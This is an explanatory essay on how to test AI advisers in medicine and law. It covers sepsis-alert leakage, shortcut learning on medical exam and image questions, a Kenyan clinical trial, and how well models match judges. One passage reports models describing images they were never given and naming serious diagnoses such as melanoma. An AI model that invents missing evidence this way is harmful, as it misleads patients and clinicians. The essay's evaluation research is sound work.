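Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US company that supplies electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model's first version on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis.

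Researchers usually count only the scores produced before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, but doctors often act before that point. In 85% of the sepsis cases, they had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which can reveal that organs are short of oxygen. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the criteria.

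Kamran and colleagues therefore added a stricter test that counted only scores from before the doctors' first order. For each patient, they took the highest score up to the cut-off:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the formal criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the doctors' first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

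About 4.9% of all the patients had sepsis, so flagging patients at random would have done as well as the model did in the bottom row.

The model may have scored badly early on because it relied on the doctors' orders, or because it had less information of every kind at that stage. The same problem applies to the human rights forecasts, since early case summaries contain less information as well as fewer hints. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they moved the cut-off from the formal criteria to the first order, the simple model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

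If the simple model shows the effect of having less information, that effect accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 drop in Epic's model, and reliance on orders accounts for the other 0.06. This split is rough because the two models also differed in other ways. The study is strong evidence that the alarm gave doctors no useful early warning in this hospital, but weaker evidence about why.

### What an ordered test reveals

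A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a troponin test, which detects a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The result gives information about the patient's heart, but even without it, the order reveals what the doctor suspects. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) investigated how much a model could predict without any test results.

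They used billing records for 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The records listed the tests, drugs and procedures charged on the first day, but contained no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The model also received basic details such as the patient's age and type of admission. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues compared its AUROC with published figures for models that used full medical records:

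| Outcome | First-day charges and basic details | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of about a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so for deaths the billing model achieved most of the improvement over guessing that the full-record model did:

(0.89 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5) ≈ 0.87

The basic details alone were fairly good predictors, so not all of this came from the doctors' decisions. The two sets of models also covered different patients and hospitals.

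Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that models with similar scores may simply be inferring what doctors already think from what they order. Their experiment shows that orders and basic details are enough for a good prediction, but it doesn't show that models with full records depend on them. In the employment tribunal study, a model trained only on 200 revealing phrases scored well, yet a model without those phrases did almost as well as one that had them. Similarly, one medical model might learn from a patient's blood pressure what another learns from the doctor's reaction to it.

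A doctor's decision to order a test, like a judge's choice of facts, can reveal what the expert thinks while looking like neutral information about the case. A model can therefore predict the outcome from either one without assessing the patient or the legal claim. However, the test order already exists when a hospital runs the model, whereas a lawyer who needs a forecast doesn't yet have the judgment.

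Kamran and colleagues call the sepsis problem "label leakage", but whether it is strictly leakage depends on what the hospital wants from the model. If the model is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis, the doctors' orders don't exist yet when the warning is needed, and scores that rely on them are inflated. If a manager wants to know how many beds the hospital will need next week, the orders are available and there is no reason to ignore them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend models based on doctors' actions for this kind of planning. But the same prediction may tell the doctor treating the patient nothing new, even if it is accurate.

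The model could also mislead the doctor who uses it. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because she suspects a condition with a poor prognosis. The result is normal and she rules the condition out, but the model still reports a high risk because she ordered the test. If she trusts the model, she may order more tests to look for something she thinks she missed.

### The updated sepsis model

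Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the formal criteria, and still 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders, depending on the health system.

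The earlier collapse therefore did not recur. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version still uses information about drugs and procedures. But the three kinds of order that Wong and colleagues checked could not have helped it before doctors placed them. Other actions might have helped it, such as giving fluids, which Kamran and colleagues had counted as a sign of suspected sepsis.

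The new test was probably easier as well. Kamran and colleagues studied patients admitted to hospital, while Wong and colleagues included everyone seen in the emergency department. At the two systems with the highest AUROCs, the typical patient without sepsis left within about five hours, and such patients are presumably easier to distinguish from sepsis cases than people with other serious illnesses. Epic's first version also did better in the new study, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the formal criteria. But the second version beat the first at every site, so the model had improved too. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so many patients won't benefit from the improvement yet.

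Most alerts from the new version are still false alarms. At the setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the new version's AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The lower figure is closer to what a doctor experiences, because she has to decide whether to act on each score as it appears.

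The definition of sepsis is another limitation. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as a sepsis case only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient had signs of organ failure. If the model flagged a patient whose infection nobody ever suspected, that would have counted as a false alarm. The label therefore still depends partly on doctors' judgment, and the AUROC partly measures how well the model predicts which patients doctors will suspect of having an infection.

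### Right diagnoses with flawed explanations

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, asked doctors to check the reasons a model gave for its diagnoses. They tested GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The model got 81.6% right and the doctors got 77.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The doctors got 95.2% when they could look things up.

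The prompt told the model to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Doctors from nine specialties checked each part against the journal's official explanation. Among the 169 correct answers, 60 had a flaw in at least one part:

| Part of the explanation | Correct answers with a flaw in this part |
|---|---|
| Description of the image | 27.2% |
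| Medical knowledge | 8.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% |
| At least one part | 35.5% |

The model therefore gave a correct answer with no detected flaws on 109 of the 207 questions, or 53%.

The flaws varied in importance. In one case the model correctly diagnosed syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the right answer without a sound reason for ruling out an eye condition that looks similar but has a very different cause. The second flaw is more worrying for a doctor who has to choose between the two conditions.

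The 35.5% figure includes explanations that the doctors rated only "partially correct", sometimes because of minor omissions. One doctor checked each question, and when a second doctor rated 34 of them, the two agreed only moderately on the image descriptions (kappa 0.47). Jin and colleagues also didn't check the doctors' own explanations, so we can't tell whether doctors who answer correctly make fewer such mistakes. The ratings cover only whether an explanation was medically sound, not whether it was faithful to how the model reached its answer.

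Newer models have replaced GPT-4V, so the percentages no longer describe current systems. But the study raises the question of how a model can misdescribe an image and still choose the right diagnosis, and one possibility is that the model didn't need the image.

### Exam questions without the right answer

Researchers can test for such shortcuts by editing the questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the answer should notice that it was missing, while one that had learned which option usually goes with which symptoms might pick a familiar wrong one. All six models did worse on the 68 edited questions:

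| Model | Original questions | Edited questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have scored the same on both versions, because the medical reasoning had not changed. That standard is too strict. A test-taker can answer the original question by recognising that one option is better than the others, but to answer the edited question she has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong.

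Imagine a doctor who uses no shortcuts and correctly rejects any given wrong option 95% of the time. On an ordinary question she nearly always picks the right answer, because it is clearly the best. On an edited question with three wrong options left, she has to reject all of them, and if her mistakes are independent she will succeed in

0.95³ ≈ 0.86

of cases. Her score falls by about 14 points, much like the drops for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both of which were trained to reason at length. The same explanation could cover the weaker models if they rejected each wrong option only about 75% of the time, since 0.75³ ≈ 0.42.

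Bedi and colleagues started with 100 edited questions, and a clinician checked whether "None of the other answers" was now correct. Only 68 were used in the test. Presumably some of the excluded questions still had another defensible answer, which suggests that ruling out every option can take medical judgment. The study had no human comparison. Giving doctors the edited questions would have shown how much harder the editing made them.

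### Questions answered without the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran a series of tests that deal better with the objection about difficulty. They used image questions from the NEJM and another medical journal, *JAMA*, and tested six models with and without the images. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. These are the results for GPT-5, where guessing on the 175 questions would score 20%:

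| Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 87% | 83% |
| NEJM | 81% | 68% |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66% | 38% |
| The same 175, with the options reordered | 71% | 32% |
| The same 175, with all four wrong options replaced | 91% | 20% |

The first two rows are not very worrying by themselves, because the questions usually describe the patient's history and a doctor could also make a good guess from that. But on the 175 questions that needed the image, GPT-5 still got 38% right without it, nearly twice the rate from random guessing.

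Gu and colleagues say in their summary that leading models "flip answers under trivial prompt changes". Their test of reordering the answer options gives only weak support for this. After reordering, GPT-5 answered about ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the image, but eight more with it. Gu and colleagues think the gain may be due to chance. The loss could be too, although three of the other four models in this test also did worse after reordering when they didn't have the image.

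The last row, where Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with answers from unrelated questions, is more informative. With the image, GPT-5's score rose to 91%, so the edit had made the questions easier when the model could use the image. Without the image, its score fell to chance. Greater difficulty can't explain this drop, so the model's success without images must have depended on the original set of options. It may have remembered the questions, which are available online, or learned which of several related diagnoses is most often the right answer.

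None of this means that the models ignored the images they were given. In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%. They take this as a sign of brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. But a model that repeated the original answers would have scored zero, so GPT-5 must have used the new images in many cases.

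In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that newer models could still do well without images. They removed the images from six widely used tests, three of them medical, without telling the models. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. That figure includes what they would have got by guessing, which is about 50% on one of the medical tests because its questions have yes-or-no answers. A model that scored 70% on such a test with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing.

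The models often described the missing images in detail. Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from an image they had not supplied, and it frequently named serious conditions, including melanoma and a type of heart attack. If a patient's photo fails to upload, such a model could return an alarming diagnosis instead of asking for the picture.

Asadi and colleagues then trained a small language model, which could not process images, on the text of more than half a million questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored both the leading models and radiologists. This is a medical counterpart to the keyword scan that sorted Dutch court documents with 96% accuracy. The model had learned patterns in how the questions were written, and its score does not measure the ability to find a tumour.

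To get a fairer test, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. In one set of microscopy questions, this left 240 of 1,042, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But the procedure also removes questions that a model guessed by luck. With five options, three models guessing independently would between them get

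1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of the questions right, so about half of the set could disappear even if the text contained no clues. The remaining questions are those on which the models' text-based guesses were wrong, which may explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the level of guessing. Asadi and colleagues themselves say that the new scores are useful only for comparing the three models with one another.

Newer models have since replaced these too. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (November 2026) still described language models as strong on multiple-choice specialist exam questions but weaker at complex medical reasoning. They proposed a test whose questions researchers can regenerate, which should make it harder for models to succeed by remembering them.

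### Advice tested on patients

Neither an exam score nor agreement with official guidelines can show whether a model's advice is good for patients. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, doctors reviewed 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used an AI adviser in 2024. The adviser's treatment guidance matched local guidelines in 1,455 records, or 99%, but the doctors found an actively harmful recommendation in 115. Only 14 records departed from the guidelines, so in at least 101 of those 115, the overall guidance had been counted as a match.

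Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. They enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

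Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI advice and 2.0% in the other group. Patients who see the same clinical officer or visit the same clinic may have similar outcomes, so Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for both. The odds of failure were then 23% lower with AI advice, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a modest improvement.

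Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits were more favourable. The odds that they rated the recorded diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher with AI advice, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. The clinical officers may have made better decisions that had little effect because most of the illnesses would have cleared up anyway. But the software also let them copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in what they recorded rather than what they did. In 1,000 reviewed cases where the system had raised its most serious alert, the officers fully followed the advice in only 195.

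Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. Few developers can run a trial that large for each new model, so expert ratings will probably remain the usual evidence. In their trial, however, better ratings did not come with a clear benefit for patients.

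## Does an adviser need to reason as experts do?

In the Kenyan trial, experts approved of decisions that brought patients no clear benefit. This raises the question of whether an AI adviser has to reason as experts do, or only has to give advice that turns out well. People who disagree about this often have different users in mind. For example, an insurer estimating the cost of a thousand lawsuits has different needs from a judge deciding one of them.

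### When a good record is enough

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, gave the classic argument for judging legal advice by its predictions. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he described law as a prediction of what courts will do, and argued that people pay lawyers to learn when the state will use its power against them. If he was right, a program that predicts this accurately gives clients what they pay for, however it reaches its predictions.

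The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and some treatments with plausible explanations turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that careful tests of accuracy should generally matter more than explanations.

Many users of court forecasts can accept an adviser that does not reason as experts do. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (Mahari and Lera, 2024) lists litigants, law firms, activists, insurers and companies that fund lawsuits among those with a strong interest in predicting judgments. An insurer with thousands of similar claims can use forecasts without knowing why any particular claim will fail, as long as the probabilities are accurate. For example, about 30% of the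 claims given a 30% chance of success should succeed.

The program's record has to come from the conditions in which the client will use it. H-BERT's high score on finished human rights judgments, for example, doesn't help an applicant whose case is pending.

A good record can also go out of date. Pasquale and Cashwell compare predicting court decisions to forecasting storms. A program with data on 10,000 past storms over Lake Ontario might predict the next one's path better than a meteorologist without the data. But the laws of physics rarely change, while human behaviour can change quickly. When a legislature amends a statute, an adviser that knows why courts decided the earlier cases can work out which of them still matter. A program with only a good record can't do this until courts have decided new cases. So even a user who cares only about accuracy may want an adviser that understands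 the reasons.

Comparing AI advisers to aspirin also has a problem. Aspirin's record rests on pain relief, which patients could feel whatever their doctors thought. An AI system that agrees with doctors has no such record until someone checks what happens to the patients. A record of correct forecasts is the right kind of evidence for a litigant, who wants to know what the court will decide. But a judge can't settle a case by predicting the court's decision, because she has to make that decision herself.

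### Why courts have to give reasons

Pasquale and Cashwell object to treating a judge as a device that turns briefs into rulings. They call this a "jurisprudence of behaviorism", after the school of psychology that studied how stimuli produce responses and left out the thinking in between. A lawyer who takes this approach looks for whatever input produces the ruling she wants, whereas persuasion gives the judge a reason to examine and possibly reject. Pasquale and Cashwell doubt that lawyers could ethically choose words just because those words had accompanied past wins, if the words influenced the judge without the judge noticing.

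Pasquale and Cashwell's main example comes from the 2016 study of human rights cases. For Article 8, the most predictive group of words included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". They warn that if the court used such a system to choose which cases to deal with first, it could give priority to cases about sons over cases about daughters, or to Russians over Poles. Better accuracy wouldn't solve this, because even if Russian applicants did win more often, that would be no reason to make a particular Polish applicant wait.

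Defenders of algorithms reply that judges are opaque too. Christine Remington, an assistant attorney general in Wisconsin, used this argument to defend software that helps with sentencing. Pasquale and Cashwell answer that judges have to explain important decisions, and that people can question and rebuke judges who discriminate. A written explanation also gives the losing side something to appeal against, even if it leaves out some of what influenced the judge.

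In countries such as England and the United States, later courts also need the reasons for a ruling. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, point out that judges there make law as well as apply it, because later courts have to decide similar cases in the same way. Suppose a court rules that a courier is an employee. The ruling helps other couriers with fixed hours if the reason is that the company set her hours, but it helps couriers who wear the company's uniform if the reason is that she wore one. A program that outputs only "employee" doesn't give later courts a rule to apply.

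Valvoda and colleagues argue that language models lacked three abilities a judge needs: the social intuition to handle a trial, the ability to make controversial moral and political choices, and the ability to justify decisions to the public. Current models write fluent justifications, so the third objection now depends more on whether the stated reasons actually produced the decision. Valvoda and colleagues also object that even a fully capable system would concentrate power and make policymakers less accountable.

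They are more optimistic about automating the work of lawyers, who can be evaluated by whether their arguments convince judges and other lawyers. They say that refusing to use language technology in law could be a moral failure, like refusing to use a new medical treatment.

One proposal they discuss would have software decide cases in the lower courts, with human judges hearing appeals. This would save time only if reviewing a decision took less work than making one. If the software gave a result without reasons, the appeal judge would have to work through the whole case from the start.

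A bare forecast could still help a judge a little. If a program gives an 80% chance that a court would dismiss a claim she is about to uphold, she might reread the file. But the forecast doesn't identify the fact or rule that would lead other judges to dismiss the claim, so she can't tell whether they would be right. She also can't tell whether this is one of the cases the program gets wrong. Bench-Capon's objection to a court with a 20% error rate applies here too, since the losing party wants to know whether their case was among the errors.

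### A forecast that a judge may not use

A forecast of a judge's decision can be useful to a litigant but improper as a basis for the ruling itself. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained models to imitate individual French appeal judges in disputes about where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors that judges may consider, such as the child's wishes and violence between the parents, but gives no rule for weighing them.

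The data covered 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. Judges chose the mother's home for 67% of the children, the father's for 22%, and shared residence for 10%. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with the most rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. The inputs, which a language model had extracted from the judgments, included what each parent had asked for, the child's preference, any abuse or neglect, and practical matters such as housing.

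One judge's model had a macro-F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best general model. But the 0.93 comes from only 63 test rulings, of which the model got three wrong, and the general model scored 0.89 on the same rulings. When Zambrano changed the balance of outcomes in the training data, the judge's model got six wrong and scored 0.87.

In a fairer comparison, Zambrano tested both kinds of model on the same rulings for all 13 judges, using three learning methods. The judge's own model did better in 31 of the 39 comparisons, and its average advantage was three to six points out of 100, depending on the method. Zambrano takes this as support for legal realism.

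Siblings could explain part of the advantage. The average case produced 1.8 rulings, and siblings often go to the same parent. Zambrano does not mention keeping siblings' rulings together when dividing the data, as Watson and colleagues did with employment claims. If one sibling's ruling was in the training data and another's was in the test data, the judge's own model could often predict the second from the first. The general model could not, because it learned from other judges' cases. The 13 judges also worked in different parts of France, so their models may have learned local differences as well as personal habits.

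Mahari and Lera have better evidence that the judge affects the outcome, because US federal trial courts assign cases at random. They studied 112,312 civil lawsuits, of which plaintiffs won about 25%. The plaintiffs' win rate differed from this average by a statistically significant amount for 38% of judges, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Some of these differences reflect the region and the period. Models that used the region, the date and details about the judge, such as past win rates and workload, were right in 56% to 65% of cases, depending on the type of lawsuit, while guessing would have been right in 50%. The judge's record therefore helps predict the outcome, but most of the uncertainty remains.

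Even a modest difference can matter in a settlement. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and a trial would cost her $15,000. With a 25% chance of winning, going to trial is worth on average

0.25 × $100,000 − $15,000 = $10,000

so she should accept an offer of $12,000. If her judge finds for plaintiffs in 35% of similar cases, the trial is worth $20,000 and she should refuse. The judge herself can't reason in this way. If she learns that she usually favours plaintiffs, that gives her no ground for favouring this one, and might be a reason to check her own thinking.

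In France, it may also be a crime to give the litigant this advice. Since 2019, French law has banned the reuse of judges' names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour. The penalty is up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €300,000. To comply, Zambrano replaced the names with ordinary French words before linking the judges to their rulings. A parent could use one of these models only if someone told her which word stood for her judge, and the law seems to forbid that.

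A judge's record can also help a lawyer argue on proper grounds. Practical matters such as housing and distance from school had 31% of the total influence on predictions in one judge's model and 9% in another's. A lawyer appearing before the first judge might reasonably spend more time on the child's school, and she would still be giving the judge relevant reasons.

Zambrano also describes Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta's study of asylum decisions, which shows that a model's score can reveal little about its legal reasoning. Their model had an F1 of 0.90 on the full data and 0.94 on a subset of six judges, three who granted asylum very often and three who rarely or never did. The score rose because these judges' habits were easier to predict, and nothing suggests the model had learned more law. An F1 of 0.94 would be excellent for an asylum seeker's lawyer trying to predict a decision, but it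 would alarm anyone who wanted the model to advise those judges.

### When the experts disagree

Scoring a model against experts assumes that their decisions are a good standard, but experts often disagree, even about what a published decision means. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three people with legal training read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answer 14 questions about the view of law in each. Any two of them gave the same answer 69% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.47.

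The opinions came from 110 cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Zheng and colleagues asked ten language models the main legal question in each case, and the models sided with the majority 91% of the time. The models may have remembered who won, because the cases date from 2005 to 2025. The figure is also hard to interpret because Supreme Court justices wrote the dissents too, and a model that reached a dissent's conclusion by sound reasoning would have been marked wrong. In a case decided five to four, the label reflects the opinion of just over half of the experts.

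Zheng and colleagues gave the models a profile of a particular justice's legal philosophy and asked how that justice would decide. The models' accuracy on dissenting answers rose from 9% to 41%, while their accuracy on the majority's answers fell from 91% to 83%. The justices disagreed in these cases, so a model that matches one group of experts contradicts another.

Expert error also limits what a high score can mean. Suppose that every legal question has one right answer, and that two equally good judges, working separately, agree in 80% of cases. If their errors are independent, each of them is right about 89% of the time, because

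0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80

A program that always gave the right answer would match either judge in only 89% of cases. One that matched a judge in 95% would have to repeat some of that judge's mistakes. Some real legal questions have no single right answer, and judges with similar training may make the same errors, so the true limit on agreement is unknown, though it is probably below 100% in most fields.

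Averaging the experts' decisions reduces the effect of individual errors, but it can favor customary decisions over well-reasoned exceptions. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that models gave in two fictional criminal cases with the average of those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. A program could do well on this measure by always giving the customary sentence, while a judge who departed from it for a good reason would do worse.

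### When judges do not follow precedent

An experiment on US federal judges shows how scoring a model by its agreement with experts can penalise it for following the law. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), the judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. The researchers varied whether an earlier case supported the lower court's decision and whether the materials made the defendant seem sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

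The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rate at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, and did not mention the defendant's character. Human experts, like language models, can therefore give unfaithful explanations.

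The same experiment with 91 students from elite US law schools had the opposite result, according to *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024). The students' decisions depended on the law and not on sympathy. Posner and Saran then gave the case to GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025). Like the students, it was strongly affected by the precedent but not by sympathy.

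In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran also tried to make the model behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another version told it to consider sympathy. Its responses sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

An invented example shows what this would do to an agreement score. Suppose judges uphold the decision against the unsympathetic defendant 75% of the time and against the sympathetic one 30% of the time, whatever the precedent. The difference of 45 points is the one Spamann and Klöhn found, but the two rates are made up. One program always follows the precedent. Another ignores the law, upholding the decision against the unsympathetic defendant and reversing it for the sympathetic one. They would agree with the judges as follows:

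| Version of the case | Program that follows precedent | Program that follows sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports upholding, unsympathetic defendant | 75% | 75% |
| Precedent supports upholding, sympathetic defendant | 30% | 70% |
| Precedent supports reversing, unsympathetic defendant | 25% | 75% |
| Precedent supports reversing, sympathetic defendant | 70% | 70% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **72.5%** |

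The program that follows the law scores no better than a coin toss, and the one that ignores it scores fairly well. Developers who selected a model by this score would choose the second program, and training any model on the judges' decisions would make it more like that program.

The experiment had only 31 judges, about 15 for each version of the precedent, so it could have missed even an effect of 30 points. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak, and a judge could have had a sound legal reason not to follow it. Later experiments support the finding on precedent better than the finding on sympathy. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries on a similar case and again found no effect of precedent. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found at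 best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions, and no effect of sympathy.

Posner and Saran argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. They also point out that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and reason that it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

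The argument about students is not convincing. Judges may be better than students at most judicial work, such as running a trial or assessing a witness, and still be worse at ignoring whether a defendant is likeable. If the judges had thought sympathy was a good reason to depart from the rule, some of them would probably also have said so, but none did. The experiment doesn't show whether they kept quiet because courts do not accept such reasons or because they did not notice the influence.

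Judges describe the job in different ways. In Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U* (2025), a discussion of Posner and Saran's study, the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says that if the law and evidence compel her to create a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it." She adds that bankruptcy judges have limited room to do what is fair. A model that never used that room would miss part of the job, but using it whenever a litigant seemed sympathetic would be worse.

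More recent models had a similar difficulty with this balance. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas the humans weighed the two against each other. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what judges would do, but they were still far more rigid than people. Here the low agreement does seem to reflect something the models lacked, at least if judges should weigh fairness against rules.

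University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026) reports a lecture in which Posner described another experiment, where the humans were more clearly at fault. Judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Scoring the models against those judges would have counted some of the models' correct answers as errors. A low score therefore doesn't prove bad reasoning, and a developer has to examine the cases where the model and the experts disagree to find out which was wrong.

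## How can an AI adviser's reasoning be tested before it is relied on?

A series of fairly simple tests can show why an AI adviser scores highly, even though nobody choosing one can examine every case in which it might disagree with the experts. Suppose a company offers an advice charity a program that forecasts the outcomes of appeals against refusals of a disability benefit. To qualify, a claimant must be unable to walk more than 50 metres. The company reports that the program agreed with the tribunal in 88% of 1,000 past appeals. The charity's caseworkers could use the forecasts to start with the appeals most likely to succeed. The charity could also let claimants ask the program whether to appeal and what to prove. The benefit, the program and all its results are invented.

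### Repeating the test under realistic conditions

The company tested the program on the facts sections of tribunal decisions, which nobody has when deciding whether to appeal. The charity therefore takes 500 of its own closed files and gives the program only the refusal letter, the appeal form and the medical evidence. Agreement falls to 76%. This figure better indicates how useful the program would be to the charity, though the drop could reflect missing information as well as the loss of hints about the outcome. The main difficulty is finding suitable files and getting permission to use them.

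The text used in testing should also resemble what users will type. Medvedeva and McBride mention ADELE, a research tool that forecasts the outcomes of Italian and Bulgarian VAT cases from claims users enter. Its developers had not trained or tested it on such claims. Kapoor and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can significantly change a language model's output. A score based on caseworkers' tidy summaries may therefore not hold when claimants describe their illness in their own words.

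Closed files can contain documents added after the ruling. Two caseworkers spend a few days reading all 500 files and find signs of the outcome in 50. The program is right on 48 of those 50 (96%), but on only 333 of the other 450 (74%). Comparing these scores suggests how much visible leakage has raised the overall score, but it doesn't account for hints the readers missed.

The charity next tries some simple baselines on the clean files, which takes a programmer about a day. Always answering "dismissed" is right 60% of the time. A program given only the length of the file is right 62% of the time, and one given only a list of giveaway phrases is right 61% of the time, so neither length nor those phrases can explain much of the adviser's 74%. But a decision tree limited to one question splits the files by whether they contain a specialist's letter, and it is right 71% of the time, only three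 points below the adviser. This gives the charity a shortcut to test for, though it doesn't prove that the adviser relies on the letter.

All these files are old, and the program's training data may include some of the rulings. The charity therefore records the program's forecasts for its next 400 appeals before the hearings. It keeps them from the caseworkers, who might otherwise prepare less carefully for an appeal with a poor forecast. Eight months later, the program has been right in 292 cases (73%), compared with 280 (70%) for the letter alone, a difference that could easily be luck.

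Recording forecasts in advance takes little work, but the results take a long time to arrive, and the company may have replaced the model by then. A correct forecast also can't show why the model was right.

### Cases where the letter and the rule disagree

Two welfare lawyers write 60 cases to find out whether the program relies on the specialist's letter. In half, the letter confirms a serious diagnosis but notes that the claimant walks a kilometre every day. In the other half, there is no specialist's letter, but a physiotherapist's records show that the claimant has to stop after 20 metres. A program that applied the 50-metre rule should get nearly all of these cases right, and one that checked only for the letter would get them all wrong.

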